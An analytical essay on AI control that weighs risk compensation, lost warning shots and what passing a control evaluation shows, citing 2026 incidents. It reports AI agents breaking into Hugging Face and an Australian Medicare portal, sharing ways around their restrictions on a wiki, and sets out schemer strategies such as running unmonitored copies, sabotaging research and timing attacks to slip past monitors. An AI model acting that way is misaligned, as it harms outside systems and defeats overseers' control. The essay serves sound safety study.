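| Control, and the companies stop where they would have anyway | 3.5 | 26% |
| Control, and the companies go to the new limit | 7.5 | 85% |
| Control fails at level 5, and the companies know this | 5 | 47% |
| Control fails at level 5, and the companies don't know this | 7.5 | Over 99% |

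In the third row, k is 5 but m is about 6.3, so control makes disaster more likely. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk "highly unlikely" in practice. In its model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins the race.

Control doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because its advocates expect it to fail against superintelligence. If companies know where control will fail and stop there, it reduces the risk even though they go further than they would without it. Risk compensation is most dangerous when companies have false confidence in control, expecting it to keep working after it has stopped.

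In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it. Control mostly makes AIs safer to use, so the model applies better to a company that relies on controlled AIs to develop the next generation than to one that only wants them to write code. Profits in this example also keep growing as the technology improves, which gives the companies a strong reason to keep developing it.

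### Would companies hold back without control?

In each model, the answer depends on how careful companies would otherwise be. Fudenberg and Koh quote remarks on this by two company leaders at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

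If these statements are sincere, the companies might hold back together but are unlikely to hold back alone, so q is high for any single company and control looks valuable. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to all of them, which gives a reason for their reluctance to act alone.

Shlegeris gives a general reply to worries of this kind in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He says it is a good bet to develop methods that give companies a better trade-off between safety and usefulness. He thinks such methods look good in all the scenarios he has considered, from companies that take safety seriously to companies that do very little about it. Good safeguards reduce the harm done by a company that will use a misaligned AI whatever anyone says, and they let a cautious company get some of the AI's benefits at a lower risk.

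This reply is convincing for the reckless company. For the cautious one, it assumes that the company will use some of the improvement to become safer, when it could use all of it to make its AI more useful. A company that accepts risk up to a fixed level would respond to a better safeguard by doing more with its AI until it reached that level again. Control would then make AI more useful but no safer, though this might still be worthwhile if the extra work made later AIs safer.

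The same reasoning applies to governments, which could impose restraint on all companies. If governments decide, because of control, that a race is tolerable, they may abandon an agreement that would have reduced the risk much more. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, mainly by lengthening the dangerous period from 18 to 69 months. A single company is unlikely to reduce the risk as much by improving its own safeguards. But if such an agreement was unlikely anyway, governments lose little by relying on control.

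### Keeping a known schemer in use

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls it plausible that developers would stop using a model they had caught trying to escape, but acknowledges that readers might find this absurdly little to ask of developers.

In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris considers what happens if developers don't shut down a scheming AI. He says even a responsible company might keep using it after deciding that its work could drastically reduce the danger from other AIs. A less responsible company might keep using it when the benefits didn't justify doing so.

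He estimates that a company that kept using such a model under similar control measures, and learned from every escape attempt it caught, would add only one to five times the risk it had run before the first catch. If that risk was 1%, the company would add another 1% to 5%. He expects the risk to fall because the company can use the attempts it catches to fix the weaknesses the model tried to exploit, improve its detectors with real examples, and eventually train the model to stop making such attempts. He thinks the company would probably have enough data to mostly solve the problem after ten to a thousand attempts.

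The chance of staying safe is

P(safe) = P(catch the first attack in time) × P(catch the next, having seen one) × P(catch the next, having seen two) × …

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing to catch the first attack. If that chance halves after every catch, the total chance that some attack succeeds is about 19%, so the later attacks together add almost as much risk as the first. If the company learns nothing, the chance that at least one of the first ten attacks succeeds is 65%, and it keeps growing with further attacks. Shlegeris's estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly a company can learn from a few examples, which he treats as an open research question.

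He is also mainly discussing sudden attacks, such as an escape attempt. A schemer that slightly damages many research results might never do anything blatant enough to give the company a clear example to learn from. The estimate covers only one model. If the company used that model to help build a more capable schemer, what the company had learned might not apply to the new one.

Shlegeris calls continuing to use a model caught scheming highly risky and suitable only for "truly desperate circumstances". He thinks a company that finds one of its production models scheming should, as a bare minimum, publicly disclose this and halt almost all use of every model that is at least as capable. It should resume only if an independent group with expertise in AI safety and no conflict of interest concludes that using the model is the company's best way to reduce risk. This should apply even if the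 company believes it has fixed the problem in a new model. Before resuming, the company should also publish the decision, its reasons and the group's membership.

He guesses that companies which deploy known schemers will not be this responsible. The critics can fairly point out that such a company could use his risk estimate to justify continuing and ignore his conditions. But if companies are likely to get into this situation, someone has to study what to do in it, and a company that would continue anyway is better off with his advice.

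Shlegeris's view of control has changed as his expectations of companies have fallen. He recalls that in mid-2023 there seemed to be an appetite for regulation, and companies talked semi-seriously about having outsiders review their safety arguments. One idea then was that a company would deploy an AI only if it had two separate safety arguments, one based on alignment and one on control. Catching the AI in an attack would destroy the alignment argument, so the company would have to stop. Shlegeris now emphasizes this idea less because he thinks companies are less likely to produce reliable safety arguments when they deploy catastrophically dangerous AIs.

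If companies will keep using AIs they know are scheming, control loses some of its value, because detecting a schemer no longer leads them to shut it down. But they will also rely on control for longer, and Shlegeris thinks it becomes somewhat more valuable on balance. He thinks research on making scheming less likely gains even more value.

### Faster research on safety and on superintelligence

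A commenter on Wentworth's essay asked why methods for getting useful research out of AIs would help alignment more than they help people build superintelligence. Companies would use the methods for both, perhaps mostly for superintelligence. The commenter added that if scheming visibly made AIs less useful for research, solving that problem would give companies a stronger commercial reason to build smarter AIs.

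Suppose, for illustration, that at the present pace building superintelligence would take 48 months and learning to align it would take 96. Only half of the alignment work would be done when superintelligence arrived. If controlled AIs made both kinds of research twelve times as fast, superintelligence would take four months and alignment eight. The alignment work would still be only half done when superintelligence arrived, and people would have four months instead of four years to notice the shortfall and respond.

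But if the company is willing to pause, the faster research helps a lot. The company has to wait only four months for the alignment work to catch up, instead of the four years it would take without the AIs, and it is much more likely to accept the shorter delay. This assumes that the AIs' alignment research is as good as the rest of their work, which is doubtful if they produce slop.

Shlegeris replied that the objection applies to almost any alignment plan that doesn't include a pause, and to anything that gives developers more options while AI is improving rapidly. He added that this did not make the objection wrong.

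His reply answers the charge that control is uniquely harmful, but control still depends on somebody deciding to pause, or at least to put far more of the AIs to work on safety than on capability.

Another commenter argued that controlling schemers would speed up work on superintelligence only as much as they would otherwise have sabotaged it. In the commenter's example, schemers make capability research twelve times as fast but hold back on safety research, making it only three times as fast. Superintelligence arrives after four months, with only an eighth of the alignment work done. Control that stopped the sabotage would raise that share to half without bringing superintelligence any closer. If schemers instead sabotaged both kinds of research equally, control would speed up both.

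Faster development also has a drawback that a simple count of research months doesn't capture. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it shortens the time researchers have to work with AIs at each level of capability. Much safety research consists of evaluating the risks of particular systems, so researchers who keep moving to new systems will learn less about each. They also get less work out of the AIs at each level before more dangerous AIs replace them.

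Controlled AIs are in effect an extra resource for the companies that have them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes the arrival more or less dangerous depends on how many companies are competing. The effect of control on the race may therefore depend on factors unrelated to how well control works.

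### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Companies have begun to use control as part of their case for deploying models. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review written with help from Claude Opus 4.6, divides such cases into three kinds of argument. A company may argue that its model cannot cause catastrophic harm, that safeguards would prevent such harm, or that the model has no dangerous aims. According to the review, Anthropic's sabotage risk reports rely heavily on safeguards. They consider nine ways a model might cause catastrophic harm and conclude that monitoring and other measures give meaningful but incomplete protection against each.

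This is what critics would expect to see if control were making deployment easier. But Anthropic combines all three kinds of argument, and according to the review, the case for current models still relies significantly on their limited capability. The company might have deployed the same models without the safeguards and written a different report. The size of k is also uncertain. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet confidently say how often the monitor on its internal agents misses misbehaviour in real use.

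Anthropic came close to describing risk compensation when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the risk of significant harm from the model's misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also called the model its best-aligned so far and compared it to an experienced mountain guide. Such a guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because people hire the guide for harder climbs and the added difficulty can outweigh the guide's extra care.

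Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that clients choose to climb a mountain, whereas people affected by AI are more like passengers on an aircraft. This matters for risk compensation because, if better safeguards lead a company to take more risk, the company gets most of the commercial benefit while other people bear much of the danger.

The Mythos case supports the idea that safer behaviour can coincide with greater total risk. It is weaker evidence about control, since Anthropic attributed the increase in risk to the model's greater abilities and wider use. Anthropic also became more careful in some respects, limiting access to selected organisations that could use the model for cyber defence and introducing a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model as an agent. However, it acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

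In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

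Anthropic's decision to drop its old pledge counts against the idea that control persuades companies to go ahead. If Anthropic had been confident that its safeguards were adequate, the pledge would not have held it back. Dropping it makes more sense if the company feared that it might lack adequate safeguards and want to continue anyway. The change therefore supports Shlegeris's expectation that developers under pressure will deploy whether or not they have good control. Having some safeguards may still have made it easier for Anthropic to give up the pledge.

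The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September 2026, follows a similar pattern. Gan notes that it commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an agreement can reduce risk by increasing safety effort but does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

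OpenAI's conduct after the break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence that a company with control measures will still hold back. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company says it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused again in September because of further misbehaviour by its agents. This second pause covered training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools, so it restricted the company's own work as well as its products.

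OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI had by then greatly extended its monitoring, the kind of safeguard that critics fear will encourage reckless releases, but it did not treat this as a sufficient reason to release the model.

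The pauses can also support the critics. When OpenAI announced the September pause, it said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). A company that makes better safeguards the condition for restarting is using control as permission to continue. If none were available, it might have to choose between a much longer pause and an openly reckless restart.

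Which of these it would choose is the same unknown as q in the earlier calculation. OpenAI was also under public pressure from the incidents when it made these decisions, and it was trying to improve its models' behaviour as well as its monitoring. Anthropic changed its policy while its models, its rivals and its safeguards were all changing. The evidence would be stronger if a company had recorded its decision to withhold a model and then reversed it solely because new safeguards had passed their tests, but that didn't happen in any of these cases.

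## Does preventing small disasters remove useful warnings?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that alerts people to a larger danger. If control prevents warning shots, people may not take the danger seriously until there is an AI that control cannot stop. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (LessWrong, March 2025), though he calls it mostly a guess about how things will play out.

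Kulveit argues that control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If alignment is failing, in this view, control mainly makes moderately large warning shots less likely, and ineffective warnings and a full AI takeover more likely.

Kulveit's reason is that the world is already hard to take over. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for instance, would be hard for anyone. An AI weak enough for control to stop would therefore usually fail even without control, but it would fail in public, and the damage would push people to act. If a company's safeguards stop the AI first, Kulveit expects the company to announce vaguely that its safety systems worked as designed, because a frank account could threaten its survival.

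He objects to safeguards that stop weak AIs but fail against strong ones, which is how control's own advocates describe control. He does not object to every way of confining an AI, since methods based on mathematical proof or a good theory have a better chance of still working as AIs improve.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt replied in the comments that this was a real concern, but he doubted that it made control harmful overall. He argued that control measures are meant to detect misbehaviour as well as block it, so they should make people more likely to find evidence of misalignment and act on it. The alternative is to avoid looking, let AIs succeed at escaping or sabotaging something, and hope that this provokes a larger response without adding even more risk. Greenblatt would be surprised if that were the better way to get evidence.

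He asked Kulveit to name events that control would prevent, that would otherwise provoke a strong response aimed at misalignment, and that would carry little enough existential risk for the warning to be worth having. The clearest example he could think of was a weak AI that escapes and tries to gain power. It would have to be capable enough to escape and build up some influence, but too weak to have much chance of getting further, and its best strategy would have to cause obvious damage. He thought this combination was unlikely.

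Greenblatt expects a capable schemer to use strategies that mostly do no visible damage. It might run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, sabotage research, manipulate people, or escape and wait until its chances are good. Of these, he thinks only an escape could provoke a much stronger response if people caught it late rather than early. News that a company had caught an AI running an unmonitored copy of itself would sound much the same as news that the AI had tried to. Without some effort at control, the company might not catch either one.

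He also expects AIs to kill people or cause other obvious harm only once they have a plausible chance of taking over, when a warning would come too late. He would be substantially less excited about control if evidence were its only benefit. He doubts that a company's alignment research could rescue it if an AI secretly gained the use of a large share of the company's computing power.

### Who sees the evidence?

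Kulveit replied that it mattered who Greenblatt meant by "we" when he wrote of "we" getting evidence. A company's safety team might see proof of misbehaviour that the public never hears about. He did not expect an AI company to go as far as shutting down after catching its new model sabotaging its work, and asked whether Greenblatt expected any company to. Redwood Research thinks a developer that knowingly kept using a schemer might at least devote a much larger share of its resources to the problem.

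One of Kulveit's examples is Sydney, a persona of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. Sydney threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist. It frightened people outside the laboratories, and some of them campaigned to "free" it, which showed early on how an AI might find human helpers. Kulveit guesses that proper control measures would have prevented all of this. Greenblatt agreed, but said that almost any method of managing an AI's behaviour would have prevented it too. He doubted that Sydney had done much to make society respond, and did not expect more incidents like it.

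Kulveit's other example is aviation safety. People in the field often knew about a danger already, but governments acted only after fatal accidents. The resulting rules required fixes that only some companies would otherwise have made.

Kulveit also expects incidents to range fairly smoothly from small accidents to catastrophes, while Greenblatt expects few public accidents before it is too late, partly because he has faster AI progress in mind. Kulveit thinks seeking power invisibly is much harder than seeking it visibly, and that even quite clever AIs will make mistakes. If so, control would stop the clumsy attempts and leave those by smarter, sneakier AIs. Another commenter thought society would hardly respond to merely strange events and would act only once many people were losing their jobs, when the outcome might already be settled.

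Kulveit also expects AIs to gain a lot of influence inside the companies, for instance through long conversations with staff about alignment. He therefore thinks the more important line of defence may be between the companies and everyone else. If he is right, evidence that stays inside a company is seen only by people the AI may already have influenced. Greenblatt was less worried about this and thought control research could deal with it.

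### Is it wrong to want warnings?

Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every year, every five years or every ten, but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses beside the river, so the large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. Building there is an example of risk compensation, but the argument about warnings doesn't depend on it. Even if nobody built closer to the river, people who had never seen a flood might not prepare for one.

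A commenter called it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots. The commenter had understood that, and objected to leaving people unprotected because of mistakes they might make later. This is a serious objection to switching off a safeguard, but a weaker one to working on something else, and most of Kulveit's readers were deciding what to work on.

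Another commenter asked whether Kulveit would also support releasing the weights of an AI able to automate whole fields of research, so that anyone could run it. This would cause visible trouble sooner, and the commenter thought it followed more naturally from Kulveit's argument than opposing control did. The commenter opposed such a release because it would kill many people and make it nearly impossible to slow AI development afterwards.

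In August 2026, after several weeks of news about AIs breaking out of tests, a blogger described a "control paradox" that comes close to this conclusion. The blogger argued that disasters are inevitable because models will keep improving and nobody is likely to solve alignment soon, and that these disasters will be milder if weaker models cause them. The blogger would rather see a dangerous, misaligned model in public use than the same model tightly controlled inside a company and driving its research.

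The blogger also calls it immoral and irresponsible to advocate weaker controls or rushed releases, because an early disaster, such as an attack on every bank in the United States, would cause a great deal of suffering. The blogger mainly asks people to talk less about containment and more about misalignment and openness inside companies, but also asks them to stop encouraging companies to hold models back, which is hard to reconcile with this moral objection. The blogger admits that the whole argument depends on a frightened public making things go better, and finds this "somewhat dubious".

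The comparison between public and internal use is also misleading, because a company that releases a model can keep using it for research. Release would then add the dangers of public use while those of internal use remained.

### When lost warnings outweigh prevented harm

A small calculation with invented figures shows what the disagreement depends on. Let E be the chance of an early catastrophe, and L the chance of a later one if nothing changes. Let w be the chance that somebody discovers a smaller incident first, r the chance that a serious response follows, and c the share of the later risk that the response removes. Then

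total risk = E + (1 − E) × L × (1 − w × r × c)

In the table, L is 40% and c is 50%. Control cuts the early risk to a fifth and uncovers more incidents, but an incident that safeguards stopped is less alarming.

| Situation | Early risk (E) | Incident discovered (w) | Serious response (r) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 5% | 60% | 30% | 39.6% |
| Control, and the company keeps incidents to itself | 1% | 90% | 2% | 40.2% |
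| Control, and the company has to report them | 1% | 90% | 15% | 37.9% |

In the second row, control slightly raises the total risk even though it prevents most early catastrophes. This stops being true if caught attempts lead to a serious response more than about 6% of the time, or if an incident without control has less than about a 48% chance of being discovered. Kulveit's argument therefore depends on failures being fairly visible without control, and on caught attempts rarely leading to a serious response. Greenblatt doubts the first condition and, to some extent, the second.

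### Responses to the 2026 incidents

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The attack nearly meets Greenblatt's three conditions. OpenAI believes its monitoring would have triggered an alert before the break-in. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, so the attack carried little existential risk, and it provoked a strong reaction. Greenblatt had mentioned cases like this, in which an AI causes havoc without an effective plan for gaining power, but his reply focused on capable schemers.

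*'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, lists reactions to the incident. A week after OpenAI admitted its part, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter. The signatories, who included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted the US government to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem, thinks the incident still has not had the attention it deserves.

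Thirty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions. Greg Casar, one of the thirty, later called the company's answers insufficient. In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked Britain's minister for AI what reporting requirements covered such incidents.

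Much of this response required little of the companies. More than 100 signed a call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks that contained no binding commitments, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary. An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, seems tougher, but OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the attack cannot have prompted it. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the investigation had begun before the disclosure.

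Some of the reaction had little to do with misalignment. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself during the attack and had to turn to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. This may help defenders, but it isn't the caution that Kulveit hopes for. He accepts that a response may be misguided or blunt, and thinks a blunt one could still be good. *Preparing for a warning shot* treats the uncertainty as a reason to decide in advance how to respond, before panic and commercial incentives shape the response.

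The history of the attack partly supports Kulveit. The signs an OpenAI team noticed in late May stayed inside the company and changed little. But Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not be the first to describe the event and present it as a success for its safeguards.

Searches for other attacks also followed the public one. Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed its three breaches on 30 July. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in 10 of 122 runs of its own hacking test, agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real targets. If better monitoring had quietly stopped OpenAI's agents in July, these searches might have started later or not at all.

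Other incidents fit Greenblatt's view better. In May and June, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Anyone could have seen the edits, but they didn't serve as a warning until independent researchers published the evidence on 4 September.

### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government website is a better test of whether disclosure can replace visible harm as a warning, because nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents the government released in November.

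On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found the breach in a review of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the public tip-off address of the agency responsible for Medicare.

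The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness four days later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its response "was not good enough". He agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Evidence can also fail to reach a company's own chief executive. OpenAI's Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and did not mention the breach. Kwon said Altman had not known about it, though others in the company had, according to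 The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

The Australian government's reaction was the most concrete described here. On 12 October, the committee running the inquiry advised placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate official review. It also promised mandatory safety standards, prompt incident reporting and a new regulator to enforce them, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

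Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless described the hack as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The breach had no known victims and came to light because the company responsible looked for it, yet it led to a plan for regulation. This counts against the idea that governments will act only after visible damage.

But the agent had really broken in, so the case shows what can follow when a company discovers a successful attack afterwards, a kind of control Kulveit was more optimistic about. It is weaker evidence of how Australia would have reacted to news that OpenAI had blocked an attempt. Some of the anger was also about the delay, and the Hugging Face attack had already made rogue agents a public issue. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to an example of catching a problem before it causes harm,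 since it followed misbehaviour in internal tests, but that was the company's own choice.

### Would mandatory reporting answer the objection?

Kulveit's argument depends on companies being free to decide what the public hears. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, and that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. Kwon said that society's representatives should make more of these decisions. The Straits Times noted in October that the United States had no system that generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, although Congress was considering legislation to create one.

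Whether a duty to report would preserve warnings depends on what it covers. If companies had to report only successful breaches of other people's systems, the attempts that control stops would stay private, and the objection would still hold. The Australian review uses broader wording, asking the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

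The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's safeguards, and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure. The committee wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

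Aviation, Kulveit's own example, has a system of this kind. In 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. After the crash, the United States set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. This supports Kulveit's argument, because it took a crash to create the system, but it also shows that a near miss can be a useful warning if people outside the company hear of it.

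In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the last 29 or so, after the company had recorded what happened. It would have made no difference to the first 54 unless OpenAI had also been monitoring its agents more closely. Companies need monitoring to have something to report, and reporting makes that monitoring more valuable as a source of warnings.

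A rule that fines companies for every problem they report could discourage them from looking for problems. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee's final report, which came out by early December, recommends that regulators not be allowed to base penalties on certain information that companies must disclose. Regulators could still investigate independently. The committee also wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a company's systems, which would make it harder for the company to publish only a sanitised account.

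Former employees are another source of information besides the company's own account. Some told the British committee about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns, and the committee lists weak whistleblower protection as another of its ten gaps.

Even complete reports might not reach the public. Australia published its review's recommendations but not its findings. A confidential report to a regulator answers part of Kulveit's complaint by getting the evidence outside the company. But he thinks accidents in the open are much more likely to provoke a response from society as a whole. People could also get used to frequent reports. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents, and a long series of blocked attempts might persuade people that the safeguards are working. A capable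 scheming AI might let a company catch it in a way that leads the company to the wrong conclusion.

Forethought, a research organisation, has discussed a similar worry about a proposal to make deals with misaligned AIs to give them less reason to rebel. A reader asked whether this would remove warning shots and leave only the rebellions that nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI could be paid for compelling evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned, which would warn people without the damage. Such evidence, like a report of a blocked attempt, would work as a warning only if it convinced people who had seen no harm.

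Governments had not yet tested these proposals by early December 2026. Australia expected to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, included incident reporting among four safeguards that he wants world leaders to agree on in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This call for reporting also followed an attack, a cyberattack on a British government department that officials believed had involved AI tools.

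## What does passing a control evaluation show?

A company can run a control evaluation to find out, before an incident happens, whether its safeguards would stop a scheming AI. In the simplest case, a red team attacks the safeguards, and if it fails to cause any outcome the company considers unacceptable, the company concludes that it can safely use the AI.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the red team's failure alone. The company also has to assume that the AI would not attack more skilfully than the red team did, and that the test resembles the AI's real work. Any AIs acting as monitors have to be trustworthy, and somebody has to respond in time when a monitor raises an alarm. The safeguards in use also have to be the ones the red team tested.

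Any of these assumptions can be false without the company noticing. Even the basic set-up of a test can be wrong. In one case, a misconfigured evaluation gave an Anthropic model access to real systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, the model mistook them for part of the exercise.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes how its author stopped believing that a control evaluation could mechanically turn a red team, some safeguards and some computing power into a reliable limit on risk. While working with Shlegeris and the AI Security Institute on an example safety case for control, the author found that every step required judgement. Somebody has to decide how far the red team may modify the AI, which harmless stand-ins for disaster the team should aim at, and how to estimate real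 danger from its success rate. Some attacks might also unfold over a longer period than any test can simulate.

The author doubts that experiments can settle all of these questions, and expects people to be very uncertain about control once AIs match top human talent. The author thinks control has a reputation for supporting strong safety arguments mostly because the AIs of the time were "toddler programmers", a description that no longer fits.

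### What 300 clean tests can rule out

Suppose that the red team makes 300 independent attempts and the safeguards stop them all. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at the usual 95% level of confidence, the result rules out success rates above about 1% but not lower ones. If the true rate were 1% and the AI attacked in each of 10,000 uses, about 100 attacks would succeed.

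Roughly, n clean attempts rule out success rates above 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the red team would need about 30,000 clean attempts. A company with a true rate of one in 10,000 would pass the 300-attempt test 97% of the time, but a company with much worse safeguards and a rate of one in 1,000 would still pass 74% of the time.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the red team tries 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, it has in effect made only ten attempts. If all ten fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

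The figure of 100 successful attacks has a large qualification, which is that a company might catch the other 9,900 and do nothing. If it stops using the AI for good the first time it catches an attack, a 1% success rate leaves only a 1% chance that any attack ever succeeds. More generally, let a be the chance that catching an attack leads the company to stop the AI. If the AI keeps attacking until it succeeds or the company stops it,

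P(an attack succeeds) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a)

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of attacks, and the AI keeps attacking until it succeeds or the company stops using it. The chance that an attack eventually succeeds is about 2% if half of the catches lead the company to stop, and about 9% if a tenth do. If none do, an attack will eventually succeed. Testing the monitor against a red team measures how often it misses attacks, but not how often a catch leads to a stop, which depends on the staff and on how much the company wants to keep using the AI.

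### The chance that the test is wrong

All of this arithmetic still takes the test at face value. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that the evaluation implies a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if its assumptions hold. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that they hold, and that the risk is 20% if they don't. The total risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

This is about 21 times the figure from the evaluation, and nearly all of it comes from cases where the evaluation is wrong. Safeguards that did ten times better in the test would reduce the total only to 2.0%. Raising the chance that the assumptions hold from 90% to 99% would reduce it to 0.3%.

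90% may be too high an estimate of the chance that every assumption is true. Five independent assumptions that are each 98% likely to be true have about a 90% chance of all being true. If each is only 90% likely, that chance falls to 59% and the total risk rises to about 8%.

Redwood Research makes a correction of this kind when it treats a measured risk of less than 1% as a real risk of 5% to 20%. If a scheming AI would cause a catastrophe half the time when the evaluation is unsound, Redwood's range implies that an evaluation is sound between about 61% and 92% of the time.

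### Assuming the worst about the AI

Control researchers have a good reply to part of this objection. They usually assume an AI that knows more and is more hostile than a real one is likely to be, so their mistakes should tend to make safeguards look worse than they are.

In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris lists the assumptions. The AI tries to subvert the safeguards all the time, knows exactly what they are, and can plan its strategy without leaving any readable trace. Its copies can coordinate, and it can attack at a precisely chosen rate, such as once in 10,000 tasks. Shlegeris doesn't think AIs with all of these abilities account for most of the risk from misalignment, but a safeguard that works against them should also work against less capable schemers.

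He compares this to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a code should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow the principle don't have to guess how much the enemy has found out.

The method can be so cautious that it makes strange assumptions about the AI. For one project, researchers needed specialised computer hardware to calculate the best rate for an AI to attack. Shlegeris calls it "basically absurd" to think that the AI could do the same calculation in its own reasoning. But he knows of no other assumption about a schemer's strategy that is as principled and as hard to distort by accident.

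Control researchers let the red team prepare the AI thoroughly, then measure how often its attacks succeed on tasks the red team has not seen. They don't assume that the AI can carry out every physically possible attack, so if it is better at attacking than the test reveals, the result will make the company too confident. Shlegeris also doubts that the idea of a trusted model is robust enough to use when control matters most.

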